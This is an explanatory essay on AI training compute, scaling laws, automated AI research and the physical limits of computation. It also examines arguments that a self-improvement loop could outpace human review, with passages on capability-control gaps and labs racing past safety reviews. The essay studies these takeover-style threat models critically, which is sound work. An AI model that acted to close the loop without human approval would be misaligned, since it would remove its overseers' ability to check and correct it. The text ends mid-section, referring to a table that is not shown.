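# How Much Compute AI Can Get, and What That Means for Arguments About AI Risk

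## Compute and the AI improvement loop

Compute is the computation that developers use to build and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The amount used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. In the last few years, AI systems have also begun to do part of the work of AI research. Some arguments about AI risk combine these two developments. They rest on the assumption that compute will become plentiful enough for AI systems to design and train their own successors, round after round, with little human involvement. Assessing that assumption requires knowing what compute makes possible and which parts of AI research people still do.

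### Measuring compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists almost entirely of these steps. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the rate of computation is measured in FLOP per second.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. The H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because two fleets with the same count can differ in memory or in the network between the chips.

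Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. If each H100 averages 40 percent of its peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would take 5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, which is about 580,000 chip-days. That is about 23 days on a cluster of 25,000 H100s, or almost 1,600 years on a single chip.

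Developers now have far more than 25,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The medians for the five developers it covers add up to about 6.1 million. A developer with one million chips could divide them into forty clusters of 25,000 and carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs side by side.

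### Three uses for the same chips

Training compute is used in the final run that produces a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. The model keeps the abilities it gains from training.

AI developers use experiment compute for trial runs, most of them much smaller than the final one, to learn which ideas work. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

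Inference compute runs the finished model. More of it lets the model do more work, such as answering customers or programming inside the laboratory. It can also improve the work, because a model often does better when it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a result that using compute for extra revision and search at this stage can work better than using it for a larger model.

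These three uses of compute overlap. Training by reinforcement learning includes a good deal of inference, because the model has to produce huge numbers of attempts. And when AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) write research code, inference serves as research labour. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers want to try.

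### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers put more compute into training. The usual measure of error is the pretraining loss. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the core of modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor on a very large body of data.

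A common form of the law is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The formula assumes that developers enlarge the model and its training data in sensible proportion as C grows.

Only the second term can shrink, and it shrinks by the same fraction each time compute grows by the same factor. If α = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the term by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Cutting another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase, which means adding ten times as much compute as in the first step. Halving the term takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute, and a trillion times the compute would still leave a quarter of it. If α = 0.1, halving takes only about a thousand times the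 compute. Predictions about what vast compute would achieve are therefore very sensitive to the value of this small exponent, which researchers can only fit on runs far smaller than those being predicted.

Within the range they have tested, developers trust the curve enough to plan by it. They fit it to small runs and use it to predict the loss of a much larger run before paying for that run. OpenAI staff, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute.

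Pretraining loss only indirectly measures what users care about. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modeled benchmark scores directly. They found that, with a fixed ratio of training tokens to model size, a simple power law links the training budget to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect any later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but points out that it does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Compute translates into ability at a different rate in that stage, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains,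 so no single curve describes how a modern model improves with compute.

### Software progress

Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. Better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods let them reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, which is how Epoch AI defines gains in software efficiency. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. Suppose a model takes 100 units of compute to train. Discovering a fourfold "compute multiplier" would let the developer train the same model with 25 units, or use 100 units to train a model that would previously have taken 400.

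Brown uses "effective compute" to mean physical capacity times the multipliers. In the scaling law, a multiplier M replaces compute C with M × C. Two independent fourfold multipliers would combine into a sixteenfold one, and Brown told investors that such discoveries do stack. They may not always, because two methods may remove the same inefficiency, and a method that helps small models may help large ones less.

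Finding multipliers takes compute too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers supply ideas and code, compute is used to test them, and a shortage of researchers or compute limits the value of the other.

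People outside an AI laboratory can't easily tell whether its progress comes from better software or more chips. One example is the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to them and found that loss on a private set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under a fixed scaling law, this faster decline means that effective compute began to grow much faster. The loss curve alone doesn't show how much of that change came from hardware and how much from better methods.

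### The steps of the loop

In an AI improvement loop, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help with the next round. Analysts have divided this work in several ways. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and allocating compute, from those of research engineers, such as writing code and fixing bugs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks. This section divides the work into six steps, which are enough to show where people now act.

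1. Propose an idea. Someone suggests a change to the model's design, data or training that might improve it. People still do most of this. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what coding agents write. The models are improving at smaller choices. For Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, researchers collected 129 moments at which a colleague had taken a detour, and asked models for a better next step. A judge, itself a Claude model, preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human had already chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

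2. Write the code. As of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Engineers set the goal and review the result, and their review has become a bottleneck.

3. Run the experiments. Agents launch runs, watch them and repair them. In one standard test at Anthropic, the model must speed up a small training program without breaking it. Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. With looser goals people step in more often. Over half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

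4. Judge the results. Someone has to decide whether a gain is real, whether it will survive at larger scale and whether it deserves more compute. People make these decisions, with a growing amount of analysis from agents.

5. Train a successor. The developer combines the ideas that worked into one large run. People decide whether to start it, enlarge it or stop it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident.

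6. Deploy it. People also approve the release. For the loop, however, the public release matters less than the day the laboratory's own staff get the model, and Toner and colleagues found that companies often put new models to work on their own research first. From then on the successor helps with the earlier steps, and the next round begins.

### How far the loop can close

Anthropic describes its work as having moved through a series of stages. Until 2023 people wrote everything themselves. Chatbots then supplied snippets that people copied into their files, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Today's agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic does not date, agents build and train the next model themselves. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and says the field has not reached it. OpenAI gives a similar account. In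 September 2026 it reported that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

These stages track how much of the work AI does, whereas Chen and colleagues classify systems by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements without human review. Almost all the papers in the survey describe systems with a human on the loop, but frontier companies publish only part of what they do, so the literature may lag behind their practice.

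Of the published systems in the survey, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with no person involved. It proposed changes to data and methods, launched the runs, read the scores and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth of about 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while the external one was not, and it changed its search in response. People had still set the objective and the range of options. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended self-improvement" for a system that also rewrites its own standard for what counts as an improvement.

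Much of the evidence on current practice comes from companies that sell the systems. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complaining that the big companies were boarding a "hype train". Some of the figures need discounting. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Research can be highly automated while people still approve every important step. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of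 its AI R&D work*, 2026). If Anthropic means the same thing by "leads", that figure could rise to 100 percent with people still approving every result. The figure would not show how carefully they check, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of its agents as separate measurements.

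## The argument from abundant compute to unsupervised self-improvement

People still set the direction of AI research, judge its results and approve new models. One argument for expecting this to change, and for worrying about the change, has four premises:

1. AI developers can obtain very large amounts of compute.
2. With that compute, machines can do the part of AI research that people do now.
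3. The resulting improvement loop keeps accelerating.
4. Taking people out of such a loop raises the risk of harm.

If all four are true, AI could move far beyond human ability in a process that nobody supervises. But the argument is missing a step, because premise 2 concerns what machines can do and doesn't establish that developers will let them do it alone. The philosopher David Chalmers dealt with a similar gap in *The Singularity* (2010), where he argued in numbered steps from human-level AI to superintelligence and attached the words "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to hold back. A rule that people must approve every new model could be one. Chalmers found resource limits harder to classify. A shortage of chips might stop a system from using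 a capacity it has, or it might mean that the system never had the capacity.

### Good, Solomonoff and Bostrom

The core idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". This reasoning does not depend on the amount of compute. Good did expect the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he thought people would have to understand more about the brain or about thinking before they could build it.

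The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made hardware central in 1985, when he argued for what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version, computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in the designers' subjective time. Once the designers are AI systems running on the chips they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so speed would pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out the infinite version, though speed and intelligence might still go far past the human level before reaching a physical limit. Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument from hardware trends.

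The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who summarised the relevant chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, gives its central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. More compute can help with both. Buying hardware may be an easy way to make a system more capable, which would mean low recalcitrance, and a system that does its own research adds to the optimization power. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system itself. He thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades.

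Grace doubted that crossover would be close. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, Google's own work speeds up by only 0.05 percent, so the feedback is negligible. It becomes strong only when a project produces most of what it needs for its own work. AI laboratories are much closer to that point than Google is in this example, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code, but code is only one input to research. Grace also asked why a developer who could gain so much from extra hardware would not have bought it already. The growth of training compute since 2020 supports her on this, because developers didn't wait for human-level AI before buying chips.

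### What follows if one premise is false

Even if developers can't get much more compute than they have now, premises 2 and 3 might still hold, because existing chips might already be enough to automate research. A shortage of new chips therefore defeats only the versions of the argument that depend on new chips.

If premise 2 is false, some part of research still requires a person, perhaps the choice of what to work on. More compute would make researchers more productive, but progress would still depend on how many there were and how fast they worked. The self-improvement loop couldn't run without them, though they wouldn't necessarily supervise it carefully.

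Premise 3 can fail even when AI does all the research. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, illustrated this with a toy example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the findings allow two AI researchers to run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two researchers finish it in two months and progress accelerates, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. The threshold is six papers, twice as many as the first doubling took. Progress can therefore accelerate even as research keeps getting harder, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

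Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) expresses the same condition as a number, r, which is how many times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The note gives rough odds that r would be above 1 for each of three feedback loops if people did nothing to slow it: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip design, and 80 percent for building more chips, the loop that depends most on factories and robots.

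A loop that didn't accelerate could still be disruptive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume no software feedback loop, no further growth in compute and slower gains in algorithms. They still expect roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. People might stop supervising the research in this case too, but they would have longer to notice problems and resume supervision.

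Speed alone doesn't establish the remaining premise, premise 4. Automated checks might catch faults as well as people do, or human review might have been catching very few. In either case, removing people would add little risk, however fast the loop ran. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a "capability-control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and what developers and institutions can monitor and interrupt. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have started with a wide margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Defenders of premise 4 therefore also have to show that people in the loop prevent harm that nothing else would prevent.

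### How much compute is "very large"?

The first premise can mean three very different things.

Theorists use the idea of unbounded compute, meaning compute with no upper limit, to separate problems that nobody knows how to solve from problems that only lack a big enough computer. Perfect chess is of the second kind, since a program could search every legal continuation to the end of the game. Superintelligence is also of the second kind, in theory. Bostrom, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, points to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent given enough computing power, but adds that the amount required is physically impossible. Some finite amounts of compute are also so far out of reach that in practice they count as unbounded. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* suggests that clever engineering might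 get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of the universe, whereas a calculation of 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ steps would have to finish before matter itself decayed.

Vast compute is finite but many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's. One thought experiment is to imagine what researchers could build with current methods and a trillion times the compute they have. A trillion times GPT-4's training compute would be about 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP, which is still far less than 10¹⁰⁰.

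Trend compute is the compute developers will have if recent growth continues for some years. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute in the largest training runs by about 3,000. A little over 17 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by a trillion, and trend compute would become vast compute. The dispute about supply is largely about how long this growth can last.

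### Search in place of understanding

In the search version of the argument, developers can use brute force without knowing how intelligence works, as long as they can generate candidates and recognise the better ones. Evolution is the usual precedent because it produced human intelligence without anyone designing it. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) reproduces Bostrom's estimate of the compute needed to repeat that process. The computer would simulate 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than nature. A very detailed model of a neuron takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP for each second of the neuron's activity. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. With much cruder neuron models, the estimate falls to 10³¹.

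The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 3.39 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were gaining one order of magnitude every 6.7 years. Bostrom concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. By these figures, a century would add about 15 orders of magnitude, which just reaches the bottom of the range and is more than twelve orders short of the top. At the end of 2025, the five developers whose chips Epoch AI has counted had a combined peak speed of about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, nine orders of magnitude below the bottom of the range and 22 below the top.

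This version therefore requires vast compute, at least if the search is as blind as evolution was. Bostrom expected programmers with foresight to do far better than evolution, but foresight is a form of the insight that compute was supposed to replace. He thought massive hardware could realistically make up for some missing mathematical understanding, but he considered this undesirable. Developers who succeed by brute force are more likely to end up with a system they don't understand, and they might still not understand it after reviewing every step of the search at leisure.

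### A workforce on the training chips

The workforce version starts from the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a very large number of copies. *AI accelerating AI progress*, the slides for Davidson's talk, gives an example with round numbers that assumes an AI able to do all the cognitive work of AI research takes four months and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, about 150 times as much compute as GPT-4.

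Four months is about 10⁷ seconds, so the chips deliver roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Each step of the model is one pass through its network, which produces one token and uses 7 × 10¹² FLOP. The chips can therefore run about 40 million steps per second.

The result is so large because training also involves processing a huge amount of text. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. Chips that spent four months training a model can therefore generate about three times as many tokens in the next four months as the model was trained on. The example implies that the model was trained on about 140 trillion tokens.

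Turning steps into workers takes another assumption, about how many tokens match a day of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* offers two. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On a set of software tasks, however, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. Davidson allowed for something worse, a model that needs a thousand steps to match one second of human work. The chips in the example run day and night and produce about 3.5 trillion tokens every 24 hours, which gives these totals:

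| Basis for one human workday | Tokens per workday | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 14 million |
| Software tasks, low figure | 800,000 | 4.3 million |
| Software tasks, high figure | 8 million | 430,000 |
| 1,000 steps per second of human work | 29 million | 120,000 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but even the lowest is twelve times the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted as employees of the leading laboratories in 2025. Two things would lower the estimates. Chips usually do less useful work per second when running a model than when training one, and if they reached 10 percent of peak speed instead of 40, every figure in the last column would fall by three quarters. The example also uses all the chips to run the AI researchers, leaving none for their experiments. All the estimates assume that the model can do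 the job, which is premise 2.

Compute growth on the current trend is enough for this version of the argument, and the hardware in the example already exists. At 40 percent of peak speed, 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second takes about 750,000 H100s, less than half of OpenAI's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was more aggressive in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected laboratories to run millions of automated researchers, soon at more than ten times human speed, on fleets that would reach tens of millions of chips by 2027.

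Davidson's slides contain two opposed estimates of how much such a workforce would speed up research. If researchers' labour drives half of all progress, ten times the labour might make progress about five times as fast. But if, for example, half of every project's duration is spent waiting for experiments that more staff could not shorten, no amount of labour would more than double the pace.

### Outpacing human review

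In the speed version of the argument, the self-improvement loop runs faster than people can check it, which could happen through the volume of work alone. If each person read 240,000 tokens a day, a laboratory would need 14 million people to read everything the chips in Davidson's example write, as many people as the chips replace. A real laboratory would sample the output or have other models read it.

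The pace of improvement also matters because safety reviews take time. Davidson considered it a real possibility that automated researchers would make software progress ten times as fast. Training algorithms, which had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, would then improve by four in a single year, roughly the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a safety review of a new model takes one month, training methods become about 8 percent more efficient during the review at the old pace, and more than twice as efficient at the faster one. At the faster pace, the laboratory may already have replaced the model by the time the reviewers finish.

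None of this requires new chips, because all the gains come from software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after AI automates AI research. Even at the low end, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of a million times as many chips using today's methods. If that is right, evidence that chip supply will level off would not refute the speed version of the argument. It is still unclear whether a software-only intelligence explosion can keep going when the compute for experiments stays fixed.

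Developers could still choose to wait for their reviewers. Davidson told his audience at Anthropic that he hoped they would, and called human approval potentially "a very sensible bottleneck to progress". He also said waiting would be hard, because laboratories can see roughly how many chips their rivals are buying but can't see a rival's software improve. A laboratory that suspected a rival of racing ahead would have a reason to stop waiting for its own reviewers.

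## Physical limits on computation

Taken at its strongest, premise 1 would give developers unlimited compute. Theorists who assume unlimited compute aren't predicting that anyone will have it.

### Why theorists assume unlimited compute

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow from the last the way steps in a calculation do. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess showed why he was wrong by describing an exhaustive search that would play perfectly, though no real machine could finish it. The Alignment Forum entry *unbounded analysis* tells both stories and adds that it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The entry argues that imagining unlimited computing power is worthwhile because someone who can't solve a problem with it certainly can't solve the problem with a real computer, and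 is probably confused about what the problem is.

AIXI, the idealised agent that Bostrom cited, does for intelligence what Shannon's program did for chess. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) observes that even unlimited compute would not make driving a car trivial, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely, and it proposes AIXI as a definition of the general problem. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. Before each action, it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then compares the possible sequences of future actions and chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

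No computer of any size can run AIXI exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's choices. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and it is too hard to establish that they are. Leike and Hutter also found a slightly less demanding version that a program can approximate, but nobody could tell when the approximation had become good.

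Hutter also designed a finite variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. Its computing time grows as *t* × 2^*l*. When *l* is 333 bits, about the length of 42 typed characters, 2^*l* exceeds 10¹⁰⁰, Arbital's rough figure for all the computation that clever engineering could get out of the universe. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, but also states that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains. AIXI therefore gives no information about how much compute developers will have, or when.

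### The energy cost of erasing a bit

For real computers, the most relevant physical limit concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. A bit that may be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and a bit that the computer has reset to 0 has only one. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit therefore lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least that much. If they are at temperature T, this takes heat of at least

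E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A colder chip has a lower minimum, but on Earth the refrigerator that cools it uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, converts the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, into FLOP per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits. Allowing a little for intermediate steps gives about 10 erasures per FLOP, and so a limit of roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that current chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency.

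Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs all produce a 0. A Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs, can compute AND without losing any. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so if the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with only reversible steps like this one, so in principle there is no minimum amount of energy a FLOP must use.

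In practice, reversible computers would still produce heat. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a computer has to erase its errors, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. Engineers had already built reversible circuits that wasted considerably less energy than conventional ones. Using such circuits on a large scale would require chipmakers to redesign their devices substantially.

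### How fast matter can compute

Quantum mechanics also limits computing speed. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise this limit, because each processor gets less energy and runs more slowly.

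Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". If all of its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (mc²) and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Even if each FLOP took 100,000 elementary operations, the laptop would be more than 30 orders of magnitude faster than an H100.

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. It is usually stated as c²/h, where h is the Planck constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. This is exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure, a difference too small to affect any argument about AI. Critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and Lloyd relied instead on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin.

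Nobody is likely to build the ultimate laptop. To use all its memory, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one in every 10¹⁰ operations produced an error, removing the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could still reach about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* extends the analysis to all the matter in the universe and again finds a finite upper bound.

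### What conventional chips can still gain

These limits are too far away to constrain anyone's plans much, but the limits of current chip technology are much closer. Almost all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from complementary pairs of transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient such chips could become by adding up the energy that a single 4-bit operation must use.

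Ho and colleagues began with the transistors. Storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and conventional chips lose that energy as heat at every switch. They assumed that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at any one time, so each operation takes at least 30 switches. Their upper estimate of 3,000 allows for control circuitry. These figures imply a limit of between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, counting only the energy used by transistors.

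Chips also use energy to charge the wires between transistors, which is probably the larger use today. The energy needed depends on the number and length of the wires, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed that voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6, and that wires could become much shorter. Counting only the energy used by wires, they estimated that maximum efficiency is between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. They found that current leaking through idle transistors was negligible.

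Ho and colleagues then drew random values from all these ranges and combined them. Their central estimate for the ceiling is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assume that energy cost rises with the square of the number of bits, so the ceiling for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a gain of about 207-fold, with a range of about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

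The estimate is uncertain because some of its input ranges were loose guesses. It also leaves out reversible logic, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory. Forethought's later figure of two orders of magnitude "within the current paradigm" isn't independent support, because it comes from the same estimate.

Newer chips have not closed much of the gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, Nvidia promises 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per second from each Rubin chip, drawing roughly 1.8 kilowatts. That is 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 1/170 of the 4-bit ceiling. Much of the advertised gain over the H100 comes from using numbers with fewer bits, and the 4-bit ceiling already reflects the lower precision.

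Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the historical pace. At that rate, a 207-fold gain over the H100, which launched in 2022, would take about 16 years, so chips would reach the ceiling around 2038. Whole systems have improved a little more slowly, by 34 percent a year according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which would move the date to about 2040.

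### A year of the world's electricity

The think tank Ember put world electricity demand in 2025 at 31,779 terawatt-hours, or 1.14 × 10²⁰ joules, as Argus Media reported in *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). If H100s used all of this electricity at peak speed, with no energy spent on cooling or networks, they would perform 1.6 × 10³² FLOP. Chips at the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling would perform 3.3 × 10³⁴.

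The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. A year of the world's electricity could power 320,000 such runs on H100s, or 66 million on chips at the energy-efficiency ceiling.

A trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a much harder target. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and a trillion times that is 3.15 × 10³⁵. Even with chips at the ceiling, a year of the world's electricity would power only about a tenth of that computation.

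This result is uncertain because the shortfall is only about one order of magnitude, or 1.4 standard deviations of the estimate. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true ceiling has roughly an 8 percent chance of being high enough to close the gap. The number format matters even more. The same electricity would yield 5.4 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 4-bit format, which passes the trillion-fold mark if a 4-bit operation is as useful in training as one of GPT-3's more precise operations. But the total would fall below the mark again if chips averaged 40 percent of peak speed while drawing full power.

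Sunlight would make up the shortfall. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of it, or 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules a year, which is about 48,000 times the world's electricity use. The table compares the two energy sources for 16-bit operations at peak speed.

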